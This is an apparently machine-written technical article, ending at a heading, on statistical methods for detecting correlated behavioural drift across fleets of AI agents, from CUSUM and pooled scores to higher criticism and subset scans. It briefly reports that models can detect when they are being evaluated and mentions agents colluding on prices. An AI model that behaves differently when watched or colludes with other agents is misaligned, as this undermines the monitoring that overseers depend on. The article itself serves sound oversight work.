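# Detecting correlated drift across a fleet of AI agents

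## What a fleet monitor measures and what counts as correlated drift

Correlated drift is a lasting change in behaviour that many AI agents show together. An operator who checks the agents one at a time can miss it, because each agent may have changed too little to set off its own alarm. The statistical methods for detecting such changes come from industrial quality control, where inspectors watch a production process for lasting shifts. Statisticians later extended these methods to networks of sensors that produce many streams of data at once. AI agents add a new kind of data and a new reason to expect many streams to change together, since many agents often run on the same model.

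There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's products, uses a workable one: an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) adds that a change in an agent's underlying language model, tools or environment can change its behaviour, which is the feature that matters most for monitoring. A fleet is a set of agents that someone monitors together. Bridgeford and Helm's fleet has 99 agents, all running on one small language model. Each answers questions as a different member of the US Congress, drawing on that member's tweets.

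Agents need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that developers run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. An agent's normal behaviour is therefore a distribution, and the record of it is the agent's baseline. Drift is a lasting change in that distribution relative to the baseline. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and participants in NIST's workshops identified how to set baselines and "deviation thresholds" as a gap in current practice.

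### What an operator can log

In principle, an operator can record every call an agent makes to its language model, every tool it uses and every message it sends to another agent. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify the identities and credit histories of new clients. The paper argues that keeping and processing a complete record soon becomes impractical, and that several parties hold the data and do not share it. Monitors therefore tend to use a few summary quantities.

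The easiest measures to collect are counts and durations, such as how often an agent calls each tool, how long it works before it stops, and how often it refuses a request or escalates it to a human. Some of these are quite steady. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. *Agent Drift* (2026) adds finer measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another, and combines twelve of them into a single weighted index. An index is easy to watch, but a change in one component may not be visible in the weighted sum.

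A second AI model can also score the agents' actions. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and a monitor can similarly give each action a suspicion score. If the operator updates the scoring model, every agent's score may shift on the same day although no agent has changed. This shift could be mistaken for correlated drift.

Using fixed test questions prevents changes in what users ask from affecting the measurement. Bridgeford and Helm asked each agent 100 questions on a topic, 25 times each, for each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. For each date, the agent could draw only on tweets up to that date. An embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers. Averaging the lists for the 25 answers to each question produced a table of 100 rows and 768 columns for each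 agent at each date. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then represents each agent at each date as a point in a space of few dimensions, with distances between points matching distances between tables as closely as possible. The distance between an agent's points for two dates is a single number that measures how far the agent moved. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but it assumes that answers to test questions reflect how the agent behaves at work. This may not hold, because Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

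### From a measurement to a standardised score

Cases per day, seconds per turn and distances between tables are not comparable as they stand. The successive measurements from one agent form its stream, and standardising puts all the streams on one scale. Write x(n,t) for the measurement from agent n at time t, m(n) for the mean of that agent's baseline and s(n) for its standard deviation. The standardised score is

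z(n,t) = (x(n,t) − m(n)) / s(n).

Suppose an agent that handles customer complaints passed an average of 20 cases a day to a human during its baseline period, with a standard deviation of 5. On Tuesday it passes on 24, so its score is (24 − 20)/5 = 0.8. A busier agent has a baseline mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. It passes on 68 cases the same day, so its score is also 0.8. Both agents have moved by the same amount relative to their usual day-to-day variation.

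The score is only as reliable as its baseline. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring a "variance floor", which is how much an agent's results vary when it repeats one task with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory all fixed. In deployment the tasks vary too, so s(n) will usually be larger than this floor. The same paper describes monitors that compare recent windows of behaviour with an adaptive baseline, which keeps updating. Updating prevents seasonal changes from accumulating in the scores, but it can also absorb a slow drift, so that z returns to zero even though the agent's behaviour is still changed.

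Even "time t" needs a careful definition in a fleet. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across distributed systems, and that communication delays prevent anyone from recording every agent's state at the same instant. In practice, t is a window, such as an hour or a day, and the operator must align the windows across agents before checking whether the agents changed together.

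### Thresholds, false alarms and delay

A per-agent threshold limits one agent's score regardless of the others' scores, for example by triggering an alarm whenever z is above 3 or below −3. A fleet-level alarm combines all the agents' scores into one statistic and applies a limit to that. The fleet is in control while nothing has drifted, and any alarm during that time is false. The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first alarm while the fleet is in control. Power is the probability that an alarm fires after a real change, and detection delay is the expected time from the start of the change to the alarm.

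For a single agent with normally distributed scores, *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the probability of a reading more than three standard deviations from the mean as 0.0027. The average run length is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings, so an operator who reads one agent once a day would see about one false alarm a year.

Suppose the complaints agent changes permanently, from an average of 20 escalations a day to 24, with the same scatter as before. Its scores then centre on 0.8 instead of zero. If the days are independent, each day's score has about a 1.4 per cent chance of falling outside the limits, which is the power of a single reading, and the average delay is about 72 days. Tightening the limits to 2 and −2 shortens the delay to between eight and nine days, but it also reduces the average run length from 370 days to 22.

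False alarms can lead people to miss real problems. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. A monitor therefore needs a false-alarm budget, which is the number or probability of false alarms that an operator accepts over a stated period. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, treat this budget as a constraint. They fix a minimum average run length, then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay. They calculate the delay for a change that occurs at the start of monitoring, which is the worst case for the rules they consider.

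### Three patterns of joint change

Xie and Siegmund's model of the problem, a useful reference point, has N streams. In control, every observation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, as good standardised scores should be. At an unknown time, the mean rises above zero in a fraction p of the streams and stays at zero in the rest. Nobody knows beforehand which streams will change, how many, or by how much.

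When p is close to one, the fleet shows a shared shift, in which most agents move slightly in the same direction. If 50 agents like the complaints agent each have scores now centred on 0.8, about 49 of them still fall within limits of 3 and −3 on a typical day. Yet about 39 of the 50 are above their own baseline means, compared with the 25 expected by chance. Similarly, NIST's handbook of statistical methods says that if the first 25 of 30 points on a single control chart fall above the centre line and the last five below, the pattern needs explaining even though every point is within the limits. A fleet-level alarm can detect a common shift because averaging across agents largely cancels their independent fluctuations but preserves the shift.

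When p is small, only a minority of agents has shifted, perhaps the few that use a particular tool. An average over the whole fleet mixes their change with noise from the unchanged agents, and Xie and Siegmund warn that this noise can cause long delays in detection. Per-agent thresholds may work well if the change is large. In a simulation of 17 agents, *Recursive Governance* (2026) injected drift into seven, and per-agent thresholds caught all seven with no false alarms among the other ten. But the injected drift was between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. A minority of agents is much harder to detect when each drifts by only a fraction of its threshold.

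Agents can also begin to fluctuate together while no agent's own distribution changes. Suppose each of the 50 agents still averages 20 escalations a day with a standard deviation of 5, but their busy days now fall on the same dates. Each agent's log looks the same as before, but the fleet's daily total varies far more. Xie and Siegmund's model can't represent this pattern because its streams are independent both before and after the change, so a monitor has to measure the correlation between streams directly. That correlation may not start at zero, since agents on similar models tend to make similar errors even without drift.

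When agents' behaviour shifts together, the shift can matter even if each agent's conduct is acceptable on its own. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives the example of price collusion, which requires a group. It also notes that one agent rapidly moving money or data between organisations may not be a concern, but vast numbers doing so might be.

The term "correlated drift" covers both a shift shared across agents and a new tendency for agents to move together, but usage is not settled. Nomotic's *Fleet Drift Scopes*, the documentation of a monitoring tool, uses "correlated drift" only for agents that drift in the same direction and "coordinated drift" for change that passes along a chain of interacting agents.

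### Shared causes, harmless and otherwise

The most obvious shared cause is an update to the underlying model, which reaches every agent that runs on it. An edited prompt can do the same. Amazon Web Services warns its customers against treating system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives before any request) as low-risk settings, because edits can fundamentally alter behaviour. A changed tool or data source affects the agents that depend on it, which may be all or a few. Bridgeford and Helm chose the COVID-19 pandemic as their test case because one outside event changed what many members of Congress were tweeting, and so changed the material that the agents drew on.

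Unlike these causes, messages between agents spread drift through the fleet over time, as an agent that has drifted may pass altered instructions or data to the next. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (2017) notes that most earlier work assumed that all the sensors, or a subset of them, change simultaneously, and studies the case where the change reaches one sensor after another. A detection rule that assumes all agents change at once can be slow to detect a change that spreads.

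Finally, users may ask for different things. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubted that more capable models were the whole explanation. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users had doubled and people back from the holidays had moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. A monitor tracking this figure could well have raised an alarm in both periods. The alarms would have been correct, because the behaviour had changed, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents had become worse.

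An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. In quality control, as Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* explains, a point outside the limits is a reason to look for the cause. For agents, the obvious place to start is the record of recent changes to models and configurations, which AWS recommends matching against anomalies. Control questions also help. Bridgeford and Helm asked their agents about candy and chocolate as well as public health, so that a general change in style, or an artefact of the embedding, would show up in both sets of answers. Because developers build agents to adapt, *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, judges an agent's behaviour within the goal it is currently pursuing, so a legitimate change of goal does not count as drift.

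The reverse error is easier to overlook. If a fleet behaved badly throughout its baseline period and continues to behave the same way, there is no drift to detect.

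## Theory: a small shift shared by most agents

The simplest fleet-level alarm adds up the agents' standardised scores and checks whether the total is too high. It is also the best one when most of the fleet shifts slightly in the same direction. A short calculation shows how much it improves on per-agent thresholds.

### Adding up the scores

Take Xie and Siegmund's model again, in which the in-control scores are independent and normal with variance one. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N scores has variance N and standard deviation √N. Dividing by √N puts the sum on the same scale as a single score:

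Z = (z(1) + z(2) + … + z(N)) / √N.

When the fleet is in control, Z has mean zero and standard deviation one. If every agent shifts by μ standard deviations, the sum rises by Nμ on average, so Z rises by Nμ/√N = μ√N, while its standard deviation stays at one. Z therefore moves ten times as far as any one agent's score in a fleet of 100, and a hundred times as far in a fleet of 10,000.

No other statistic has more power against a common shift. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, take as their starting point. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of the data if the change has happened, divided by their density if it has not. The lemma says that, for a given probability of false alarm, a test that compares this ratio with a threshold misses the fewest real changes. For one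 score and a shift of μ, the logarithm of the ratio is μz − μ²/2. The scores are independent, so the logarithms add, and the total for the fleet is

μ(z(1) + … + z(N)) − Nμ²/2.

This expression depends on the data only through the sum of the scores, and for any positive μ, a larger sum is stronger evidence of a change. An operator can therefore use the best test without knowing how large the shift is.

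The shifts do not have to be equal. If half of 100 agents shift by 0.2 and the other half by 0.8, Z moves by 5, the same as if all of them shifted by 0.5. An operator who knew which agents had shifted more could raise this to 5.8 by giving them more weight, but operators rarely know this. The sum loses much more sensitivity when most agents have not shifted at all, and that case calls for different statistics. The sum also assumes that the agents' noise is independent. Shared noise does not cancel, so the threshold for Z would have to be higher.

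### One check of a hundred agents

In this example, the means of 100 independent agents all rise by 0.5, which takes the complaints agent from 20 escalations a day to 22.5. The operator checks the fleet once a day, looks only for increases, and accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.001 per check, or about one false alarm in 1,000 days.

With per-agent thresholds, the agents have to share this budget. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) point out in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* that a large system can have a significant false-alarm rate even when the rate for each stream is well controlled. If each of the 100 agents had a limit of 3, at least one would cross it in about 13 per cent of checks even when nothing was wrong. Dividing the budget equally gives each agent a false-alarm probability of 0.00001, which requires a limit of 4.26. An agent whose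 mean has risen to 0.5 crosses that limit about once in 12,000 checks, so with 100 such agents, at least one crosses it in about 0.8 per cent of checks.

The pooled statistic Z has a single threshold, which uses the whole false-alarm budget and is set at 3.09. The shift moves the mean of Z from zero to 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the alarm fires in about 97 per cent of checks. The data and the budget are the same in both cases.

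The difference arises because a per-agent alarm depends only on the most extreme score. The highest of 100 in-control scores is typically about 2.5. After the shift it is typically about 3, still far below the limit of 4.26, and the slight rise in the other 99 scores has no effect on the alarm. For some agent to cross its limit in 90 per cent of checks, the common shift would have to be about 2.26, or 31 escalations a day instead of 20. The pooled statistic reaches 90 per cent with a shift of 0.44, or about 22 escalations a day.

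One advantage of per-agent thresholds is that the alarm identifies an agent. A high value of Z shows that the fleet has moved but not which agents moved, so the operator must check the individual scores. With a shift of 0.5, one day's scores would not be enough to tell whether a particular agent had moved.

### Shifts in opposite directions

The sum has an obvious weakness. Suppose a model update makes half of the agents escalate more and the other half less, by 0.5 in each case. The changes cancel, Z stays centred on zero, and the alarm fires no more often than it would in control. Squaring the scores before adding them prevents the cancellation:

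Q = z(1)² + z(2)² + … + z(N)².

In control, Q has mean N and variance 2N. A shift of μ in either direction adds μ² to the expected square of an agent's score, so if every agent shifts by μ, the mean of Q rises by Nμ². For the 100 agents, it rises from 100 to 125. The in-control standard deviation of Q is √200, or about 14.1, so this is a rise of only about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 5 for Z. With the same false-alarm budget, the threshold for Q is about 149, and the alarm fires in about 8 per cent of checks on the shifted fleet. This rate is the same whether the agents shift in the same direction or in different directions.

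The gap between the statistics widens as the fleet grows. The table gives the smallest common shift, in standard deviations, that each rule detects in 90 per cent of checks with a false-alarm probability of 0.001.

| Rule | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Per-agent thresholds | 2.26 | 1.70 |
| Sum of squares (Q) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Sum (Z) | 0.44 | 0.044 |

With a hundred times as many agents, Z can detect a shift one-tenth as large. Q can detect a shift only about three and a half times smaller, because it responds to the square of the shift. Per-agent thresholds improve little, because a larger fleet offers more chances of an extreme score but also splits the budget among more agents.

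Even so, the sum of squares is a sensible choice when the operator can't predict the direction of the change. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) note in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that it maximises power against the least favourable pattern of shifts when one knows only that the squared shifts add up to at least a given amount. An operator can also run both statistics and give each half of the false-alarm budget. The threshold for Z then rises from 3.09 to 3.29, and Z still fires in about 96 per cent of checks after the common shift of 0.5.

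### Accumulating evidence over time

Because drift lasts, yesterday's scores also carry evidence about it. A chart that judges each reading separately, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, throws this evidence away. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it. E. S. Page introduced this procedure in 1954. For a single agent and a shift of μ that the operator wants to detect, it is

W(t) = max(W(t−1) + μz(t) − μ²/2, 0), starting from W(0) = 0.

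Each reading adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total W, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. For a shift of μ = 0.8, a score of z adds 0.8z − 0.32. Scores of 0.9, −0.2 and 1.5 on successive days therefore add 0.40, −0.48 and 0.88, so W goes from 0.40 to zero and then to 0.88. Before any shift, the steps average −μ²/2, so W keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of μ, they average +μ²/2, and W climbs until it reaches a threshold b and triggers an alarm.

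Raising the threshold b reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay in detecting a change. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of sequential statistics, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that a threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. He also showed that no rule with the same run length has a much shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated series whose mean rises by 0.1 at the 500th reading, a change too small to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would detect a change sooner, but in this series it gives a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay comes from one simulated series, so the average delay may differ.

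For the complaints agent's shift of 0.8, limits of 3 and −3 on each day's score give an average delay of about 72 days. A pair of CUSUMs, one for increases and one for decreases, detects the shift in about 14 days when the threshold is chosen to give the same average run length.

Time and fleet size enter the calculation in the same way. Every reading from a shifted agent adds μ²/2 to the expected evidence, whichever agent it comes from. A hundred readings from one agent are therefore worth as much as one reading from each of a hundred agents, and averaging either set reduces the noise by a factor of ten. Chan (2015), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, quotes a lower bound on the delay that makes this explicit. For a long average run length γ, the delay is at least about

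2 log γ / (μ² × number of shifted streams).

With γ = 1,000 and μ = 0.5, the formula gives a detection delay of 55 readings when one agent has shifted, 5.5 when ten have, and 0.55 when a hundred have. In practice, a delay of 0.55 means detection at the first reading after the change. The formula is an approximation for a fixed number of streams and very rare false alarms, so the 0.55 figure shows only that delay no longer limits detection.

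A per-agent monitor that accumulates evidence would also detect a lasting shift of 0.5 eventually. Suppose each of the 100 agents has its own CUSUM, tuned to a shift of 0.5, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 checks across the whole fleet. After the shift, a typical agent takes about 67 checks to cross its threshold, and the first of the 100 to cross takes about 23. The pooled statistic Z usually raises an alarm on the first check. Pooling therefore detects the shift about three weeks sooner with daily checks, or about a day sooner with hourly checks. Whether this matters depends on how much damage the fleet could do in the meantime.

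### Combining the CUSUMs

There are two ways to accumulate evidence across both agents and time. Alexander Tartakovsky and Venugopal Veeravalli proposed adding the log-likelihood ratios of all the streams at each time and then running one CUSUM on the totals. Their rule assumes that every stream changes at the same moment. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, reverses the order. Each stream has its own CUSUM, and the alarm fires when the sum

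W(1,t) + W(2,t) + … + W(N,t)

exceeds a threshold. Each CUSUM restarts on its own, so the agents can begin to drift on different dates.

Mei's rule also needs little memory, since each agent's monitor stores only one number. If several parties hold a fleet's logs and do not want to share them, each could report only its agents' CUSUMs. The reports can even be incomplete. In a simulation of 100 streams by Liu and colleagues, each stream reported only when its CUSUM was at least 0.5. Before any change, at most about 61 per cent of the streams reported at any one time on average, and the detection delays were almost the same as with full reporting.

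In the same simulation, Liu and colleagues compare Mei's sum with a rule that raises an alarm when any single CUSUM is too high. They set both rules to an average run length of about 5,000 readings and shifted the means by one standard deviation. With all 100 streams shifted, the single-CUSUM rule took 8.7 readings on average to raise an alarm, and Mei's sum took 2.0. With 50 streams shifted, the figures were 9.5 and 2.9. Mei's sum loses its advantage when only about five streams shift.

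Xie and Siegmund simulated Mei's rule in the same setting, with almost the same threshold, and report a delay of 3.0 readings where Liu and colleagues report 2.0. Xie and Siegmund's delays for this rule are about one reading longer whether one stream shifts or all do, so the two papers probably count the first reading differently. Xie and Siegmund also tested a smaller shift of 0.7 in all 100 streams, keeping the rules that assume a shift size tuned to a shift of one. A rule based on the largest single-stream statistic took 12.1 readings to detect the shift, Mei's rule took 3.4, and a close relative of the Tartakovsky–Veeravalli rule took 2.1. When 10,000 streams all shift by one, Chan reports delays of 9.4 readings for the single-stream rule and 1.0 for Mei's.

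Mei's rule is a little slower than full pooling because a CUSUM is never negative, so 100 of them add up to a sizeable total even when no stream has shifted. Liu and colleagues had to set the threshold for the sum at 88.66, compared with 11.27 for a single CUSUM. Mei proves that the rule asymptotically minimises the delay for every possible combination of affected streams. But Xie and Siegmund point out that this guarantee holds in the limit of an infinitely high threshold, and fails if the operator has specified the wrong distributions.

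Mei's rule, the sum of CUSUMs, allows for changes that start at different times in different streams. When Chan simulated such changes, however, it was no faster than the better of two rules that Chan designed for simultaneous changes. Both took 20.7 readings to detect a shift of 0.5, and Mei's rule was slower for a shift of 1.3, at 10.0 readings against 7.9. Simplicity is therefore as much a reason as speed to use the sum of CUSUMs in a fleet of agents.

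### Nagaraj's theorem on "emergent ensemble risk"

*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) applies the idea of a joint alarm to an institution that runs several generative AI models, each of which keeps adapting after release. A theorem in the paper states that every model can pass its own check while the group fails a joint one. Nagaraj presents this as the central argument for monitoring models together.

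In the model, each agent's state is a short list of numbers. Random noise moves these numbers, and a restoring force pulls them back towards zero. An agent's risk measure V is half the sum of the squares of its numbers, and the joint monitor tracks the total of V over all agents. A hidden drift pushes every agent in the same direction and raises each agent's expected V by a fraction δ. With δ = 0.7, for example, V averages 1.7 times its normal level.

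Nagaraj flags an agent if its expected V is more than twice the normal level, but flags the group if the joint V is more than 1 + δ/2 times its normal level. Since V rises by a fraction δ in every agent, the joint V rises by the same fraction. For any δ between zero and one, 1 + δ is below 2 and above 1 + δ/2, so the shift triggers the group check but not the individual checks, which proves the theorem.

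The gap in the theorem therefore comes entirely from the choice of limits. If both limits were twice the normal level, neither check would flag anything. If both were 1 + δ/2 times the normal level, the joint check would flag the group and the individual checks would flag every agent. The joint limit also depends on δ, which an operator would not know in advance. More fundamentally, pooling helps by reducing noise, and the theorem can't show this benefit because it compares expected values, which have no noise.

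Nagaraj's study C5 adds noise to a long simulation of ten agents, each with a state of four numbers. Without drift, V averages 0.0249 per agent, and the individual limit is twice that, 0.0498. With a drift of δ = 0.7, the agents' averages lie between 0.036 and 0.044, so none is flagged. The joint V is 0.414, which exceeds its limit of 0.373 (1.5 times the normal level), so the joint alarm fires. But if the individual limit were also 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten agents would exceed it, and if the joint limit were twice the normal level, the joint alarm would not fire.

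Setting both limits by their false-alarm probability gives a fairer comparison. Because V is built from four squared numbers, its standard deviation at any moment is about 71 per cent of its mean, or 0.018. Nagaraj estimates that the run contains about 400 independent samples per agent, and averaging over these reduces the noise to about 0.0009. If a total false-alarm probability of 0.001 is divided among ten agents, the individual limit is about 0.028. All ten drifting agents are well above this limit, so the drift is detectable in each agent alone. The individual checks in C5 miss it because their limit is about 28 standard deviations above normal.

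Pooling would have an advantage in this system if the operator had less data. Suppose the operator sees the ten agents at a single moment and accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.001. After the drift, the joint V would exceed its threshold about a third of the time, while at least one agent would exceed its own threshold about 4 per cent of the time. Adding the 40 numbers would work far better than adding their squares, since C5 pushes them all in the same direction. That sum would move by 5.3 standard deviations and trigger an alarm about 99 per cent of the time, provided the operator was looking for a rise in every number.

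The simulated agents are linear diffusions, not language models. In C5 the agents do not interact, so their joint drift comes only from the identical push that the simulation gives each one. Nagaraj states that the simulations check the analysis of an idealised model and are not evidence that production systems behave like it. The model's state would have to represent something measurable in a real agent, such as a summary statistic of its behaviour, and the paper does not test whether any such quantity follows these dynamics.

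## Theory: a shift confined to some of the agents

When only a few agents drift, the pooled statistic Z loses much of its power, because the other agents add noise to the sum but no shift. If K of N agents shift by μ standard deviations, Z rises by Kμ/√N. Suppose 50 agents in a fleet of 1,000 use a tool that has changed, and their means all rise by 1.5 standard deviations. Z then rises by 50 × 1.5/√1000, or 2.4. With the same false-alarm probability as before, 0.001 per check, the alarm fires in about 24 per cent of checks. About 92 agents would have to shift for it to fire in 90 per cent of checks. If the operator knew which 50 agents were affected and pooled only those, the statistic would rise by 1.5 × √50, or 10.6, and the operator would almost never miss the change.

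Accumulating evidence over time does not remove the problem. Xie and Siegmund point out that in the Tartakovsky–Veeravalli rule, which runs one CUSUM for the whole fleet, the streams from unshifted agents tend to cancel those from shifted agents. On average, each unshifted agent lowers the total by as much as a shifted agent raises it, so if fewer than half the agents have shifted, the total keeps falling after the change. Xie and Siegmund simulated a version that limits this effect, with one of 100 streams shifted by one standard deviation. That version still took 82.0 readings to raise an alarm, compared with 25.5 for a rule based on the largest single-stream statistic.

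### The largest score and the number of moderate ones

The most obvious remedy, checking only the largest score instead of the sum, as per-agent thresholds do, can still miss the shift. For 1,000 agents, the limit for each is 4.75. An agent whose mean has risen by 1.5 crosses this limit about once in 1,750 checks, so even with 50 such agents the alarm fires only about 3 per cent of the time. The highest score among the 50 is typically about 3.7, which is unusual but still below the limit.

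Counting the agents that score above a moderate level works better here. When no agents have shifted, about 23 of 1,000 score above 2, and the standard deviation of that count is 4.7. After the shift, the expected count rises by about 14, or 3.0 standard deviations. An alarm that fires when at least 40 agents score above 2 stays within the same limit on false alarms and detects the drift in about a third of checks.

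The best rule depends on the pattern of drift. The table gives the percentage of checks in which each rule fires, for 1,000 agents and a false-alarm probability of at most 0.001. The count uses a level of 2 in the first case and 3 in the others.

| Rule | 50 agents shifted by 1.5 | 10 agents shifted by 3 | 1 agent shifted by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (Z) | 24 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Count above a moderate level | 33 | 46 | 0.3 |
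| Largest score | 3 | 33 | 60 |

### Higher criticism

An operator who doesn't know the size of the shift can't reliably choose a good level for the count. Higher criticism tries many levels and keeps the most surprising result. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976, in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant. Donoho and Jin extended his test from the 5 per cent level to a range of levels.

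The calculation starts by turning each agent's score into a p-value, which is the probability that an in-control score would be at least as high. A score of 2 has a p-value of 0.023. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and writes p(i) for the i-th. The higher criticism statistic is

HC = the maximum, over i from 1 to N/2, of √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).

Each term compares i/N, the fraction of agents with p-values up to p(i), with p(i), the fraction expected by chance. The denominator converts the difference into standard deviations. If the 37th smallest p-value among 1,000 agents is 0.023, 37 agents have scores of about 2 or more, compared with 23 expected by chance, and the term is about 3.0.

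Taking a maximum over many levels makes a high value more likely by chance, so the threshold has to rise. Donoho and Jin (2015) found the necessary thresholds by simulation in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. For 1,000 streams, they are 3.17 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, 3.95 for 1 per cent and 5.03 for 0.1 per cent. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, 47 agents would have to score above 2 to trigger the alarm, compared with 40 if the operator had chosen in advance to test only that level. Searching over levels therefore loses part of the gain, but it allows an excess at any other level to trigger the alarm too. The threshold hardly rises with the size of the fleet. For 125,000 streams, it is only 3.30 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

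These thresholds apply to a modified version that leaves out p-values of 1/N or less. Without this modification, one extreme score can dominate the statistic, and the 0.1 per cent threshold for 1,000 streams is about 30.

The thresholds are also reliable only if the p-values are correct. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review applies higher criticism to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and obtains a score of 6.1. The estimated probability of such a score is about 0.00005 using simulated normal data, but about 0.01 using random shuffles of the real data. An operator who relied on the normal distribution could therefore get far more false alarms than planned.

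### Which shifts any method can detect

Some combinations of shift size and number of affected agents are beyond the reach of every method. Donoho and Jin describe the limit, building on work by Yuri Ingster and Jin. They write the affected fraction as N^(−β), so that a larger β means fewer affected agents, and the shift as √(2r log N), so that a larger r means a larger shift. When β is between 1/2 and 1, reliable detection in a very large fleet requires r to exceed

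- β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4;
- (1 − √(1−β))², if β is above 3/4.

This curve is the detection boundary. Below it, even a likelihood-ratio test given the fraction of agents that shifted and the size of the shift does no better than guessing. As the fleet grows, the chances of a false alarm and of a missed change can both approach zero above the boundary, and higher criticism achieves this everywhere in that region without requiring either quantity.

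A test based on the largest score has the boundary (1 − √(1−β))² for every β. In this limiting sense, it is as good as higher criticism when β is at least 3/4, meaning that no more than about N^(1/4) agents are affected. The table converts both boundaries into shifts for a fleet of 10,000 agents.

| Agents shifted | Boundary for any method | Boundary for the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
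| 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The pooled sum becomes effective when more than about √N agents shift (100 of 10,000), and it then detects shifts too small for the largest score to detect. In the example, 50 of 1,000 agents shift, which is more than √1000 (about 32), so Z does not do much worse than the count.

Two other common ways of combining p-values do worse than higher criticism. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, fails for every β above 1/2, for much the same reason as the pooled sum. Methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among flagged streams) have the same boundary as the largest score.

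Donoho and Jin show that for small shifts the clearest excess is at scores near 2μ, even though shifted agents are most common near μ. Very few agents of either kind score as high as 2μ, but a much larger share of those that do are shifted. In the 1,000-agent example, about 25 shifted agents and 63 unshifted ones score above 1.5, while about three shifted agents and one unshifted one score above 3. A fleet of this size is too small to follow the rule exactly, because a count of four is so noisy. Its expected excess is greatest near a score of 2.3.

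These boundaries all describe the limit of an infinitely large fleet, and real fleets can be far from that limit. Donoho and Jin calculate one case above the boundary, with r = 0.05 and √N streams affected. Even with ten billion streams, the shift produces an expected excess of only about 2.3 standard deviations at the best level, which is less than the typical in-control value of higher criticism, about 2.5. An operator should therefore use the boundary to rule out hopeless cases, and run simulations to check whether a shift above it can be detected in practice.

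### Scanning for the most anomalous group

A subset scan looks for the group of agents whose scores are jointly the most unusual. The result for a group of k agents is the sum of their scores divided by √k, and the alarm depends on the highest result. For any size k, the k agents with the highest scores form the best group, so the scan can sort the scores and check only one group of each size. For a fleet of 1,000, that means checking 1,000 groups instead of about 10^301.

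Because the scan picks its agents after seeing their scores, it produces high values even when nothing has changed. With 1,000 in-control agents, the best group typically contains about 270 of them and has a value of about 20. If 50 agents shift by 1.5, the value rises to about 22.5. By a normal approximation, a threshold set for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 detects this shift in a little over half of checks, more often than any rule in the first table. But if ten agents shift by 3, the scan detects the shift only about 10 per cent of the time, because a group of hundreds of agents dilutes the change in those ten.

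Scans work much better when the operator can limit the search to groups of agents that are likely to drift together, such as those with the same tool, prompt or model version. Suppose the 1,000 agents divide into 20 groups of 50, each with its own tool. Splitting the false-alarm budget equally among the groups gives each a threshold of 3.89. A shift of 1.5 in one whole group raises its statistic by 10.6, and even a shift of 0.73 would be detected in 90 per cent of checks. The advantage disappears if the cause of the drift affects agents in many groups but only a few in each. If the 50 shifted agents are spread evenly over all 20 groups, each group's statistic rises by only about 0.5.

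### Mixture procedures

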